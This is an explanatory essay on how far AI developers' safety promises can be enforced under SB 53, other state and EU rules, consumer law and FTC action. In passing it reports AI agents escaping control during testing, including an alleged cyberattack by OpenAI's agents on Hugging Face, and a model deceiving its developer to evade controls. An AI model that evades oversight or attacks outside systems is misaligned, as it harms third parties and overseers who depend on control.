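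The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company skipped a promised test on four models, a court might find four violations or a single continuing one, a difference of up to $3 million. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as not making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

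### Changes and false statements

A large developer can weaken its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, a term the law doesn't define, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

During the 30 days, a company's published framework can differ from the one it follows. Suppose a company adopts a looser testing rule on 1 March, releases a model under that rule on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Until then, the public text is stricter than the rule the company is following, and SB 53 doesn't specify which version applies to the release. The published version seems the better answer, because otherwise a company accused of a violation could claim that it had changed the rule a few weeks earlier but hadn't yet published the change. A company can avoid this dispute by publishing the new rule before following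 it.

The rules on false statements cover more than the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

These rules can apply to a voluntary commitments page, a blog post or an interview. Under them, "we test every model" is more useful to a critic than "we will test every model". The second is a firmer commitment, but the first is easier to prove false. A promise about the future doesn't become a false statement just because the company later breaks it. The state would need evidence that the promise was misleading when the company made it, for instance because the company never planned to keep it.

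Here is how the law might apply to four invented sentences if the company didn't do what they describe:

| Sentence on the company's page | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release" | A false statement under SB 53, unless the company reasonably believed it |
| "We will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release" | A violation if the promise is also in the compliance framework; otherwise only if it was misleading when the company made it |
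| "We do not train on customers' data by default" | Outside SB 53, though consumer law may apply |
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Too vague to prove false |

No case under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, although The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violations over its missing risk tiers. The lack of a public case doesn't mean the state has cleared anyone. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

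SB 53's reporting rules have proved narrower than many people expected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on the scale specified in its definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's view on reporting doesn't settle whether OpenAI followed its framework or described its safeguards accurately, which are separate duties.

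### New York, Europe and Washington

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On that timetable, New York can't use the act to punish a company for anything it did in 2026.

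The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that don't sign have to show this some other way. Breaking the code is therefore not automatically illegal, though it would give the European Commission a good reason to ask questions. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, but no fine had become public by early December. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, far more than California could collect for one violation of SB 53.

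SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. No federal statute is known to have displaced SB 53 as of early December 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report on how to put the law into practice, describes the federal government as still grappling with the same questions as California. An inventory should still record when someone last checked for pre-emption, because an act of Congress could make a binding commitment voluntary again.

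### One promise in one of two documents

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking the framework it requires them to publish, which gives them a reason to keep a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework is for complying with SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework. A voluntary policy lets a company aim higher than the law requires without risking a penalty if it falls short. The company can also withdraw its promises more easily, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to hold back models it couldn't make safe.

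OpenAI's sentence about estimating the harm from loss of control appears only in its compliance framework, so it is a practical example of the division between that framework and the voluntary document. Suppose OpenAI stopped making these estimates next spring and told nobody. The table compares what would happen now with what would happen if the sentence appeared only in the voluntary document.

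| Question | Sentence in the compliance framework | Sentence only in the voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| What would the attorney general have to show? | OpenAI didn't make the estimates | OpenAI misled people about making them |
| What might OpenAI argue? | The sentence describes what it "currently" does, so it isn't a lasting duty | The sentence was true when OpenAI published it |
| How could OpenAI drop the practice? | Revise the framework, then publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Edit the document |
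| What is the maximum penalty under SB 53? | $1 million per violation | The same for a false statement, but nothing for merely stopping |

OpenAI's best argument in the second case would weaken over time. If it left the sentence online for a year after it stopped making the estimates, readers would still be learning something untrue from its website.

A court might also reject the companies' division between the two documents. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and not by its title or by which document the company has chosen for compliance. On a literal reading, the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both fit that definition, so the attorney general could argue that the companies must comply with them too.

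A developer would answer that the law calls for "a" framework covering ten subjects, and that it has published one. This reading is probably better, because the alternative would punish companies for writing down anything beyond the minimum, whereas the law encourages developers to disclose more about their models than it requires. But until a court decides, a company would be rash to assume that the word "voluntary" protects it.

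An inventory should label each promise "voluntary" or "binding" according to where the exact promise appears. To classify Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, for example, a reader should check whether the compliance framework includes that promise or adopts the Responsible Scaling Policy as a whole. If it does neither, a late report would break the promise but would be hard to treat as a violation of SB 53.

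### When a public assurance misleads

Consumer law can apply to promises unrelated to SB 53. A company may be free to publish no commitments, but if it reassures the public, it can't do so deceptively.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco. The case grew out of the Hugging Face incident. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with assurances that:

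- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- it monitored its models robustly
- it tested them in research environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage
- it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight

The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state still has to prove these allegations.

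Most of these assurances describe what OpenAI was doing, rather than what it would do. They would rate poorly as commitments because they have no deadlines and leave little public evidence. But they are more useful for this kind of lawsuit than a well-drafted promise, because the state can compare each one with what was happening inside the company when OpenAI published it.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which allows the state to base claims on violations of other laws. Readers can check whether the state has done this with SB 53 by searching the individual counts for section 22757, where SB 53 begins.

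For a claim of deception, California courts ask whether a statement is likely to mislead the public, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who believed it. The other law in the caption, public nuisance, concerns interference with rights that a community shares, and OpenAI could lose on that claim even if it had never promised anything.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as large, but a misleading statement can reach many people. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the penalty would be $250 million per defendant. If it instead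 counted each statement once, the penalty would be trivial and the court orders would matter far more.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Pusateri's complaint about fairness is reasonable, but a misleading statement by OpenAI would still be misleading even if other companies had the same problem. The reports could help OpenAI more, although they came after the assurances at issue.

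Legal action can also produce evidence that outsiders could not get by asking. According to the complaint, as Xinhua describes it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an investigation with the power to demand documents roughly tripled the known total. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so even a subpoena may not produce a complete record.

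Other states besides California have tried this route. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A group of other states sued in October over similar alleged assurances to users, including children. These suits concern a consumer product, so it is much easier to see who relied on an assurance than it is with a promise about model weights.

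The FTC can act nationally. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies, and that it planned to make top executives testify.

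The FTC's demand for both marketing materials and records of safeguards suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The demand isn't an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case. A statement is deceptive under federal law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it gets an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

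This test leaves out some commitments. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised to share information about threats with governments, so a false statement about that might not meet the test. A false claim that an independent auditor had approved the company's safeguards would be more likely to matter, especially to business customers. The Accord has no penalties of its own, but the FTC could still act against a signatory that advertised an audit it hadn't had.

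### Agreements and statements to investors

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in October 2025, when it needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to block its plan to reorganize as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation. Attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so Bonta had leverage that readers of a web page don't. In September, he and Delaware's attorney general had written to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this (MLex, 2025).

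OpenAI and the state of California agreed to a memorandum of understanding about the company's recapitalization plan. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose, that OpenAI prioritizes safety, and that it stays in California. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the plan and announced terms that let a safety committee of the foundation halt the release of a model. Under those terms, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety.

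These terms differ from a commitments page in three ways. OpenAI gave them in exchange for something, so it can't easily describe them later as aspirations. It can't change them by editing its website. The other party also has lawyers, investigators and a reason to keep a copy. But an agreement can be as vague as a commitments page. A requirement to "prioritize" safety is a broad standard, and a committee with the power to stop a release may never use it. The caption of California's November 2026 complaint doesn't cite the state's charity laws, and no public case has yet tested the memorandum.

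Customers can use the same method on a smaller scale. A hospital that cares about a developer's promise to publish a system card before every release could ask to have that promise written into its contract, along with a right to cancel if the developer breaks it. A large customer might get these terms, but an individual subscriber almost certainly wouldn't and would have to look for promises in the standard terms of service.

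A promise may also be enforceable if it was made to investors. A company that sells shares, whether private or listed, can be liable for misleading buyers about something important. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, which shows that it can penalize false claims about the technology. A safety commitment would be harder to enforce, because investors would have to show that it mattered to the value of their shares, and courts often dismiss general assurances as sales talk. Listed companies also have some protection for forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings. The strongest case would probably involve a specific false statement of fact, such as a claim in a share prospectus that outside experts had tested every model.

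### Whether liability weakens promises

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of missing a reporting deadline, and missing it would bring a $1 million penalty, promising to meet the deadline costs the developer $100,000 on average. It can reduce that cost to almost nothing by leaving out the deadline or adding "where practicable". If many companies did this, enforcement would leave the public with fewer promises worth checking.

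OpenAI's compliance framework offers some support for this worry. Its "where appropriate" clauses and its promise about Model Reports are much looser than the rule on risk scores in the company's 2025 account of its voluntary framework. OpenAI's lawyers may well have worded the compliance framework more cautiously because breaking it can lead to a penalty.

But companies also write vaguely when nobody can punish them, as they did in the 2023 White House commitments, which had no penalties. The timing also doesn't clearly suggest that liability led companies to drop promises. In March 2025, six months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for its next level of safeguards. The following year it withdrew its pledge to hold back unsafe models, but that pledge was in its voluntary policy.

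SB 53's penalties are also probably too small to explain much. The $100,000 in the example is 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Consumer suits are a more serious threat because a court can order a company to change its practices and give up profits. A company worried about a case like California's could easily protect itself by deleting its assurances without changing its conduct. It is too early to know whether OpenAI or its competitors will do this, but anyone with copies of their safety pages from before 16 November can check.

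A law can limit this problem by making some promises compulsory. The California Legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The missing Seoul frameworks support that finding. Under SB 53, a large enough company can't avoid liability by staying silent, because failing to publish a framework is itself a violation. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

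OpenAI's compliance framework is evidence for this side too. Some of its firmest provisions closely match SB 53:

| Subject | Requirement in SB 53 | OpenAI's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Log material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |

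OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm than the enforceable document does, so on this point, at least, the enforceable document commits OpenAI to consider more risks.

The legal minimum can still be low. SB 53 makes a company describe its thresholds, but the company could set them so high that none of its models would ever reach them. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it, with late amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and took assessments of internal models out of public view. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

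AI developers sometimes want stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company already under scrutiny may prefer clear rules that also bind its competitors over the uncertainty of a consumer lawsuit. California Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to tighten the state's rules and slow down AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

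On the evidence so far, the law has been good at getting companies to publish documents and meet dates. The worry about liability is more convincing for promises that go beyond what the law requires. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements, so a company that puts an ambitious testing deadline in its compliance framework, tries hard to meet it and finishes a week late is not protected. California could reduce the incentive to leave such deadlines out by extending the exception to commitments that exceed the legal minimum, if the company promptly reports missing one.
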